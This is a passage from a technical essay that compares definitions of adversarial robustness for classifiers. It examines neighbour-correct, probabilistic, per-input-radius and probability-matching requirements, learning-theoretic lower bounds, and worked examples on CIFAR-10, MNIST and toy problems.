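The pairs in both equations must be inputs with labels they can actually have. Otherwise every input would appear with every label, and both equations would be false whenever there are two classes. Zhang and Sun derive Equation 32 using what they call the triangle inequality, but the inequality they print only restates that distance is symmetric. Equation 32 follows from Equation 31 by setting x = x₁.

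They introduce Equation 31 by supposing that a classifier is consistent "at x", but the equation covers every x, and step 4 needs it to hold at every input along the path. No single classifier can satisfy it at all of those inputs when labels vary. If one classifier were correct and stable at every input, its predictions at the neighbours would also be correct, because each neighbour is itself a centre. The contradiction would then show that no such classifier exists, and the supposition in step 1 could still be true.

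The argument works if each centre x has its own classifier. A classifier that always predicts the label of x is correct at x and stable around it, so under the supposition in step 1, every neighbour of x would have the same label as x. This holds for every x, so the remaining steps follow.

A defender of the standard definition could instead make the weaker claim that the certified centres of one particular classifier have correct neighbours. This holds for the true rule in the strip example, which is correct around every centre where it is stable. The last such centre on a path from 10 towards the strip is at 1, before the label changes, so no contradiction arises.

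The argument also fails if a gap wider than ε separates the labelled inputs of different classes. Zhang and Sun say that most classification tasks have a connected input space, which is plausible for the space of all possible images. With ε = 2/255, any colour picture can turn into any other in at most 128 steps, since no colour value has to change by more than 255 brightness levels. If every picture between a boat and a dog has a label, the label has to change at some step. But many of those pictures would be faded mixtures that nobody would photograph, and people might reasonably say they show neither a boat nor a dog. If those mixtures have no label, the path contains a gap. Yang and colleagues found no two differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images closer than 54 brightness levels, so that dataset has such gaps at this ε.

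Gourdeau and colleagues used a similar chain in 2019 to criticise the standard definition. If the vicinities of the inputs that occur overlap to form one connected region, no classifier can meet that definition everywhere unless the true label is constant. Zhang and Sun require both stability and correctness, whereas Gourdeau and colleagues require only correctness. The choice can't be settled by logic alone, because proving that the two properties differ doesn't establish which of them people should want.

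### Neighbours without recorded labels

The most practical objection to the requirement is that a verifier would have nothing to compare the predictions with:

1. A verifier can check a prediction only against a label that someone has supplied.
2. A test set supplies the labels of the centres but not those of their other neighbours.
3. A certificate should contain only what a verifier can check.
4. Therefore, a certificate should not require correct neighbours.

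Premise 2 does not hold for every problem, because a known rule can supply the missing labels. For temperatures, a verifier could divide the vicinity at 0 °C. Around 0.2 °C with ε = 0.5, it would have to prove that the classifier predicts "freezing" from −0.3 to 0 °C and "not freezing" above 0 °C and up to 0.7 °C. These are two ordinary verification problems. But people seldom train a classifier when they already have such a rule, except perhaps to replace a slow calculation with a faster one.

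For photographs, the tester would have to ask people for the labels. In their later work on local queries, Gourdeau and colleagues recall an experiment by Baum and Lang in which a learning algorithm chose images of handwritten characters for people to label, and people often found the images meaningless. Small perturbations of a real image should be easier to recognise, and people did agree on many of the altered MNIST digits. Still, they could label only a tiny fraction of the images in any vicinity.

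Even an authority that answered every question might not be enough to confirm that a classifier labels every neighbour correctly. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that, if the inputs are lists of fractions, a search could try every neighbour in turn. It would eventually find a mistake if there were one, but it would never finish if there were none.

Premise 3 is reasonable for certificates, but it doesn't determine what robustness means. A classifier can be correct at every neighbour even if nobody can prove it. Ordinary accuracy is similar, since developers estimate it from a test set because nobody knows a classifier's exact error rate on future inputs. The neighbours' lack of labels also gives no reason to think the centre's label is right for them.

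### A standard that every classifier fails

The argument from usefulness is that such a standard can't help anyone choose a classifier:

1. A measure of robustness should help people choose between classifiers.
2. If every classifier fails at every input, they all get the same score.
3. When every input has an uncertain label, every classifier fails the neighbour-correct definition everywhere.
4. Therefore, the requirement of correct neighbours is useless for such data.

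Premise 3 is true only if "correct" means equal to every label that could occur, as in Formula 19. In the noisy-threshold example, judging neighbours by the Bayes label restored a useful ranking. The failure in premise 3 therefore comes from the choice of label, which a tester can change while still requiring correct neighbours.

Changing the label doesn't solve every ranking problem, though. Suppose inputs are strings of random bits, the true label is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, there is no label noise, and an attacker can flip one bit. One eighth of the strings have label 1, and flipping any of the three bits changes it to 0. Another three eighths have exactly one 0 among the three bits, and flipping that bit changes their label to 1. So half of the strings have a neighbour with a different label.

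| Definition | True rule | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 87.5% |
| Ground-truth | 100% | 50% |
| Neighbour-correct | 50% | 50% |

As in the strip example, the two classifiers tie under the neighbour-correct definition, while the standard definition ranks the one that ignores its input higher. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* proves that the standard definition gives this ranking for every rule of this kind, however many bits it uses, when the bits are uniformly random and the attacker can flip one. Premise 1 therefore also counts against the standard definition, because a ranking that puts the wrong classifier first does not help in choosing between them.

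### The cost of learning to be correct nearby

The last argument is about training:

1. A definition of robustness is practical only if a learner can meet it with a realistic amount of data.
2. A learner that sees only labelled examples often can't learn to be correct at every neighbour.
3. Therefore, requiring correct neighbours is often impractical.

Gourdeau and colleagues provide the main evidence for premise 2. In their setting, inputs are strings of n bits and labels contain no noise. A learner receives random labelled examples and must, with high probability, return a classifier that fails at only a small share of centres. Learning is efficient if the number of examples the learner needs grows at most polynomially in n and in the inverse of the permitted failure rates.

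They use the ground-truth definition. The neighbour-correct definition also requires stability, so every classifier fails it at least as often. So if learners can't reach a low failure rate under the ground-truth definition, they can't under the neighbour-correct definition either.

#### No guarantee for every distribution

Their Theorem 5 shows that if the attacker can flip even one bit, a learner that must work for every distribution of inputs can be efficient only for a trivial family of rules. A family is trivial if it consists of one rule, or of two rules that give opposite answers at every input, so that a single example identifies the right one.

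The proof extends the earlier example of two rules, one that outputs the first bit of a string and one that outputs the second. The two bits were always equal in that example, but the proof lets such rules disagree on natural inputs, so rarely that a learner is unlikely to notice. If the two bits differ in one input in a million, a sample of 10,000 examples has about a 99% chance of containing no input on which the rules disagree. Choosing the wrong rule then causes only one ordinary error in a million inputs, but any classifier still fails under attack for at least half of the centres when judged by one of the two rules.

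One objection is that the distribution is contrived. A learner that has only seen inputs whose first two bits agree can hardly know how to label inputs where they differ, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* concedes that it may be unfair to expect good performance on such inputs. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for all distributions, but leaves open whether one is possible for more natural distributions.

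#### How many flips a learner can withstand

Gourdeau and colleagues next studied monotone conjunctions, which output 1 only if every bit on a certain list is 1. They used the uniform distribution, which makes all strings equally likely, so the inputs are not contrived. Their Theorem 9 shows that efficient learning is still impossible if the number of bits the attacker can flip grows faster than the logarithm of n.

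Long lists are hard to learn because they almost never produce the label 1. Suppose the attacker can flip 10 bits, and consider two rules with separate lists of 20 bits. Each rule outputs 1 for only about one string in a million, so a sample of 100,000 examples has about an 83% chance of containing only strings that both rules label 0. The learner then has no evidence about which list is right.

However, about 59% of strings already have at least 10 of the second rule's bits set to 1. The attacker can set the rest to 1, and then the second rule outputs 1 while the first almost always still outputs 0. Any classifier must therefore fail for at least 29% of centres under one of the two rules.

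*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* gives a more exact lower limit on the number of examples. If the attacker can flip b bits, the learner needs at least 2^(κb) examples for any κ below 2, provided b is large enough for the chosen κ and the strings are long enough. With κ = 1.7, this is about 131,000 examples for 10 flips and 17 billion for 20. Without an attacker, the number needed is only proportional to n.

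Learning is feasible when the attacker is weaker. Gourdeau and colleagues prove (Theorem 10) that monotone conjunctions are efficiently learnable if the number of bits the attacker can flip grows no faster than a multiple of log n. The distribution doesn't have to be uniform, but flipping one bit must never change a string's probability by more than a fixed factor.

The proof uses a simple learner that starts with all n bits on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in an example with label 1. If the true list is short, examples with label 1 are common enough for the learner to find the list exactly. If the true list is long, the learner may keep too many bits, but it makes mistakes only on strings with the true label 1, and a weak attacker can rarely reach such a string.

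*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* extends the positive result to decision lists, which apply if-then rules in order, each testing at most a fixed number of bits.

These results support premise 2 for strong attackers and contradict it for weak ones. They don't show which case applies to photographs. An attack on a CIFAR-10 image at 2/255 can change all 3,072 values, but each only slightly, whereas flipping a bit changes that bit completely.

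#### Learners that can ask questions

Premise 2 assumes a learner that only receives examples. If it can also query the label of any string, monotone conjunctions become easy to learn. The learner starts with the string of all 1s, which always has the label 1, then sets each bit to 0 in turn, leaving the others at 1, and queries the new label. The label changes exactly when that bit is on the list. For strings of 1,000 bits, the learner can find the rule with 1,000 queries, and a classifier that uses the rule is correct at every neighbour, however many bits the attacker can flip.

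These questions concern strings that would almost never occur naturally. Local membership queries avoid this by restricting the learner to questions about inputs near its training examples, but Gourdeau and colleagues found that they don't let an efficient learner withstand more flips. Under the uniform distribution, the total number of examples and questions still grows exponentially with the number of flips. If the list is long, nearly all the strings around a typical example are labelled 0, so the learner finds out little about the list from most answers.

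They therefore proposed a more powerful aid, the local equivalence query. The learner submits its current classifier and one of its training examples to an oracle, an imaginary source of correct answers. The oracle either confirms that the classifier is correct within a certain distance of that example or returns a neighbour where it is wrong.

If the oracle covers a smaller distance than the attacker, a learner still can't succeed for every distribution. Suppose the attacker can flip three bits, the oracle covers two, and the only input that occurs is the string of all 0s. One rule outputs 1 if the first three bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for the first four bits. Both rules output 0 for every string the oracle can check, but they disagree on the string whose first three bits are 1 and the rest 0, which the attacker can reach.

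If the oracle covers the attacker's whole range, the difficulty largely disappears. For strings of 1,000 bits and conjunctions that may also require some bits to be 0, Gourdeau and colleagues prove a bound that comes to about 110,000 examples for a 1% failure rate with 99% confidence. The learner needs at most 2,000 more queries than examples. Both limits hold for any distribution and any number of flips.

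But this oracle would already solve the problem of missing labels. Answering each query requires knowing whether a classifier is correct throughout a vicinity, which someone testing it on photographs can't determine. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest approximating the oracle with an attack that finds misclassified neighbours. An ordinary attack can't do this reliably, because it looks for predictions that differ from the centre's label, and such a prediction may be correct.

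Learning under the standard definition needs less data. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that it can succeed for every distribution. Their method gives every neighbour of a training example that example's label, so the learner needs no further information. The same method also works for the ground-truth definition if those labels are right, but otherwise it saves data by training the classifier on false labels.

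## What a robustness requirement can ask for instead

Zhang and Sun suggest that the measured drops in accuracy may be a reason to rethink the robustness requirement. Researchers still use the standard definition. For example, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) counts the inputs that withstand every perturbation up to one fixed ε. Others have proposed letting some neighbours fail or giving each input its own ε, and one group compares probabilities instead of labels.

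### Letting some predictions change

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed that a classifier should withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. A centre x with label y passes if

P( h(x′) = y ) ≥ 1 − κ

where x′ is a random neighbour of x and κ is the tolerance, such as 1% or 10%. They argue that worst-case training gives up accuracy to guard against a few rare perturbations. Their own method draws random neighbours of each training example and minimises the average loss over the worst share κ of them.

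The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The third column uses κ = 1%.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Right at 99% of neighbours | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| On attacked images | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| With a tolerance | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Training with a tolerance lowers ordinary accuracy by about half a point and gives the best score in the third column. The next-best method in the full comparison scored 82.90%, so the lead is 5.65 points, not the "more than six" stated in the text. But an attacker who searches for the remaining 1% of neighbours succeeds on nearly every image. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, training with a tolerance scores 0.2 points higher in the third column than training on attacked images, but its accuracy under attack is 26% instead of 94%.

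A calculation by Robey and colleagues for two Gaussian classes helps to explain both results. They proved that the gap between the best score with tolerance κ and the best ordinary accuracy vanishes as the number of input values grows for any κ above zero, but not at κ = 0. An attacker moves an input straight towards the other class by the full ε, whereas a random perturbation moves it mostly sideways. With 3,072 values and the ℓ2 distance, 99% of random perturbations move the input less than 0.042ε towards the other class. A classifier that keeps only this small margin therefore passes, even though an attacker can easily cross the margin.

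Robey and colleagues also say that a tolerance removes the need for extra data that robust learning can create, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the claim. The proposition behind it shows only that, for any chosen tolerance, there is some family of classifiers for which the claim is true.

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) also consider random perturbations, but they estimate an upper bound on a network's mean squared error instead of counting failures. Their measure takes little computation because it needs only the network's outputs. The bound holds with high probability for random noise, so it gives no protection against an attacker either.

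### The upper bound with a tolerance

Zhang and Sun derived an upper bound for this kind of requirement in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*. In their version, a centre passes if

h(x) = y and P( h(x′) ≠ h(x) ) ≤ κ

This is slightly stricter than the version of Robey and colleagues, which also passes a misclassified centre if enough of its neighbours receive the centre's label. Zhang and Sun defend accepting a tolerance by noting that safety certification in fields such as aviation requires the probability of a violation to be below a threshold, not zero. That argument is good for accidental perturbations but not for ones an attacker chooses.

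Their main result is that the bound for a tolerance κ is no higher than the bound for the standard definition with a smaller radius. For the ℓ∞ distance and inputs with n values, the smaller radius is

ε × (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

The formula follows from counting shared neighbours:

1. Suppose two centres pass with different predictions.
2. Any neighbour they share has a prediction that differs from at least one of theirs.
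3. Each centre tolerates a share κ of such neighbours, so the two vicinities can share at most 2κ of their volume.
4. If the centres are a distance D apart, their vicinities share at least (1 − D/2ε)^n of their volume.
5. D is therefore at least twice the smaller radius, so some classifier could give both centres a constant prediction within that radius.

At κ = 0.1, the smaller radius is 0.55ε for inputs made up of two numbers, but only about 0.0005ε for CIFAR-10 images, which are made up of 3,072. With ε = 2/255, the CIFAR-10 radius is about a thousandth of a brightness step. Digital images change in whole steps, so the smaller vicinity contains only the image itself, and the standard definition requires only a correct prediction on that image. Even if κ were one in a million, the radius would be only 0.004ε.

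Zhang and Sun found that, for their image datasets, the bound with a tolerance of κ = 0.1 was close to the bound on ordinary accuracy and over 27% higher than the bound for the standard definition. On Moons, the three bounds differed by at most 7%. On Chan, the bound with the tolerance was close to the one for the standard definition and over 20% below the one for ordinary accuracy.

The gap for images may overstate the gain from the tolerance, because the lower figure comes from the same formula as the claimed 67.49% ceiling for CIFAR-10, and that ceiling is probably too low.

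The higher figures are doubtful too. The best CIFAR-10 network in Zhang and Sun's tests came within 0.2% of the bound with a tolerance, which puts that bound at about 91%. Robey and colleagues had reported 91.45% for the same κ and an ε four times as large, though a larger ε should lower the bound. Chance variation could explain a difference this small. *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy* (Merkli et al., 2022) starts from a CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary accuracy of 97.8%, which is harder to explain because Zhang and Sun's estimated Bayes error of 5.2% allows at most 94.8%.

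In the same work, Zhang and Sun prove that the best classifier under their definition predicts, at each input, the class it predicts most often nearby. To improve existing classifiers, they therefore replaced each prediction with a majority vote of the classifier's predictions at 100 sampled neighbours. The score rose in all twelve tests, by 0.1 to 5.3 points. But the condition they prove depends only on the classifier's predictions, not on the labels, so a classifier that always predicts the same class meets it on any data.

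### Letting some neighbours be wrong

Neither version of the tolerance uses the neighbours' own labels, so the always-0 classifier keeps its advantage over the true rule in the strip example. With κ = 0.1, the true rule no longer fails at centres where the edge of the strip cuts off less than a tenth of the vicinity. This raises its score from 90% to 92%, but the always-0 classifier still scores 95%. The two tie only at κ = 0.25.

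A tester could apply the tolerance to the labels instead and pass a centre if

P( h(x′) ≠ y′ ) ≤ κ

where y′ is the label sampled with the neighbour x′. This reverses the ranking:

| Requirement in the strip example, κ = 0.1 | True rule | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of neighbours get a prediction other than the centre's label | 92% | 95% |
| At most 10% of neighbours are misclassified | 100% | 91% |

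Allowing a fraction κ of neighbours to be misclassified also removes most of the trouble with noisy labels. In the noisy-threshold example, where 5% of labels are flipped, the best classifier is right about all of 100 sampled neighbours at only 0.6% of centres. With κ = 0.1 it may be wrong about up to ten of them, and it passes at about 98.9% of centres. As the number of neighbours grows, its score approaches 100% and the score of the classifier that wrongly switches at 0.5 approaches 93.1%, so more sampling separates the two classifiers, whereas it makes both fail when no errors are allowed.

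This works only if κ is above the noise rate. With κ = 0.03, the best classifier passes at about 26% of centres with 100 neighbours and about 0.1% with 1,000, approaching zero as the number of neighbours grows. A tester therefore has to know roughly how noisy the labels are. If the noise varies, one value of κ may not suit every input, because where the posterior is 60/40 every classifier gets at least 40% of the labels wrong.

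Setting κ well above the noise rate allows a classifier to pass despite real mistakes. With 5% noise and κ = 0.1, it can mislabel up to 5.6% of a vicinity through such mistakes and still pass, however many neighbours the tester samples. An attacker could look for the mislabelled neighbours. The test also needs labels for the neighbours.

### A radius for each input

Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue for the requirement mentioned earlier, that a prediction should stay constant for as far as the Bayes classifier's does. Let r_h(x) be the distance from x to the nearest change in the classifier's prediction, and r_B(x) the same distance for the Bayes classifier. A classifier fails at x if

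h(x) ≠ y or r_h(x) < r_B(x)

The Bayes classifier can fail only in the first way, so its score equals its ordinary accuracy. In the strip example, the true rule scores 100% and the always-0 classifier scores 95%. There is no need for a separate requirement that neighbours be labelled correctly, because the Bayes label is constant within r_B(x). A stable prediction that matches the Bayes label at x therefore matches it throughout that distance.

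Requiring robustness at a fixed ε can be too strict, as it is for the true rule in the strip example. Chowdhury and Urner show that it can also be too weak. Suppose label 0 occurs at the points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9), and label 1 at (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2). A horizontal boundary at height 1 is robust at all four points for ε = 0.1, the largest value the left pair allows. But the right pair is 1.1 apart, so a better boundary would rise on that side to pass midway between the two points, 0.55 from each.

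How much a fixed ε distorts the result depends on how many inputs are near the Bayes classifier's boundary. If 2% of inputs are within ε of it, then by Chowdhury and Urner's first theorem, the Bayes classifier's score under the standard definition is at most two points below the best possible. Likewise, the ordinary accuracy of the most robust classifier is at most two points below the maximum. But the two classifiers can still disagree on half of all inputs when most labels are nearly random, because very different predictions can then have almost the same accuracy.

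Requiring a constant prediction over the full distance r_B(x) is very strict. In the noisy-threshold example, the Bayes prediction at the centre 9 stays the same for 9 units, but the classifier that switches at 0.5 changes its prediction after 8.5 units and so fails. It fails at every centre above 0.25 and scores 47.6%, although its ordinary accuracy is 92.75%. Misplacing the switch by 0.001 would give nearly the same score. Requiring a constant prediction for half of r_B(x) is more sensible. The misplaced classifier then scores 90.3% and the best one 95%.

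Finding r_B(x) is the harder problem. Chowdhury and Urner's substitute, a fraction of the distance to the nearest example with a different label, becomes too short when labels are noisy, and it can be too long for images. The closest differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images that Yang and colleagues found are 54 brightness steps apart, so half the distance is at least 27 steps for every training image. Perturbations of 25 steps can mislead people about what a CIFAR-10 image shows. On MNIST, half the smallest distance is 0.37, but people saw a different digit in about a quarter of the images that a researcher had altered by hand within 0.3. Under the substitute, a classifier would have to keep its prediction constant across these changes, because the nearest image of another class in the dataset is farther away than the nearest possible one.

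We can also conclude little about images from the guarantees for learning such a classifier. Chowdhury and Urner's theorem for nearest-neighbour classification requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* also uses regions that vary by input, but it requires the learner's robust score in those regions to approach the Bayes classifier's accuracy only in the limit of unlimited data.

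### Matching the probabilities of the labels

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, start from the probabilities that a network assigns to the classes. The usual robust training loss compares the network's probabilities at each neighbour with the posterior at the centre. If the posterior varies, even a network that reports it perfectly has a positive loss. Their alternative, called SCORE, compares them with the posterior at the neighbour itself:

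average over x of the maximum over x′ in V(x) of KL( p(· | x′) ‖ p̂(· | x′) )

Here p̂ is the network's set of probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are equal. A network that reports the posterior exactly therefore has a SCORE of zero, however noisy the labels are. If a neighbour's labels are split 90/10, SCORE requires the network to report those probabilities, whereas Formula 19 requires a single prediction that matches both labels.

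To minimise SCORE directly, a developer would have to know how the posterior changes from one input to the next. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this and found the estimates too variable to use easily. They therefore replaced KL with a true distance between sets of probabilities, for which they could prove

|M − C| ≤ S ≤ M + C

S is the SCORE loss, M is the usual robust loss, and C is the average of the largest distance between the posterior at a centre and the posterior at any of its neighbours. The upper limit on S follows from the triangle inequality, because the distance from the network's output to the neighbour's posterior is at most the distance from the output to the centre's posterior plus the distance between the two posteriors. Reducing M therefore reduces S at first, but once M falls below C, further reductions raise the lower limit on S. In a simulation with one-dimensional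 inputs, C was about 0.12, and S began to rise when M had fallen to roughly that value.

In the noisy-threshold example, M is the same for a network that matches the posterior and for a worse one, but S is lower for the better network. Distance here is the sum of the absolute differences in the two class probabilities. The posterior changes from 95/5 to 5/95 at 0, a distance of 1.8, and 5% of centres have that change in their vicinity, so C = 0.09. A network that reports the posterior exactly has M = 0.09 and S = 0. A network that makes the same change at 0.5 also has M = 0.09, but its S is 0.135.

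In practice, Pang and colleagues minimised M with squared error in place of KL. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, one of their networks reached 88.61% ordinary accuracy and 61.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The method they built on had reached 85.97% and 60.73% with the same type of network. The gain in ordinary accuracy is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the network matches the posterior better at the neighbours, which nobody measured.

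Pang and colleagues' test for correct predictions makes the same simplification. When converted to single labels, SCORE requires the prediction at every neighbour to equal that neighbour's Bayes label. They assume that the Bayes label doesn't change within the vicinity, which turns the requirement back into the standard definition. This assumption is plausible for most photographs at 8/255, and the standard definition already checks for correct predictions at neighbours when it holds. If the Bayes label does change, their test can't detect the resulting error.

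### Separate scores and abstention

The standard definition combines two conditions in one number, but a tester can report them separately without extra labels. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) defines the robust error alongside the ordinary error. Chowdhury and Urner split the robust error into misclassified centres and centres within ε of a change in prediction. A centre can be either, both or neither, and the table gives these four outcomes for the noisy-threshold example.

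| Outcome at the centre | Switch at 0 | Switch at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and stable | 90.25% | 90.25% |
| Correct but unstable | 4.75% | 2.5% |
| Wrong but stable | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| Wrong and unstable | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Certified robust accuracy includes only the first row, where the classifiers tie. The other rows show that one of them makes more mistakes near its switch, but not whether predictions at the neighbours are correct. The always-0 classifier would therefore still look perfectly stable in the strip example, but its ordinary accuracy of 95%, compared with 100% for the true rule, would at least show that its stability comes with lower accuracy.

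Merkli et al. focus on the third row, which they call robust inaccuracy. They train a network to be stable where it is right and unstable where it is wrong, then have it abstain when its prediction is unstable. A second model can then make the prediction instead. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255, they report that this raised robust accuracy from 26.2% to 87.8% and ordinary accuracy from 97.8% to 98.0%. They measured robust accuracy by running attacks, so the robust figures are not certified.

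Abstention is practical because a system can check stability on unlabelled inputs. Verification may be too slow to run for every prediction, but some networks limit by design how fast their outputs can change as the input changes. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such networks, they provide a certificate in the same forward pass that produces the prediction. Like other certificates, this one covers only stability.

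In the strip example, suppose the true rule abstains wherever its prediction is unstable. It then answers on 90% of inputs and is never wrong, even if an attacker moves the input first, because it gives no answer near an edge. However, it abstains on the other 10%, where it would have been right, and an attacker can force it to abstain by moving an input close to an edge. The always-0 classifier never abstains, because its prediction never changes, so it still mislabels every input in the strip.
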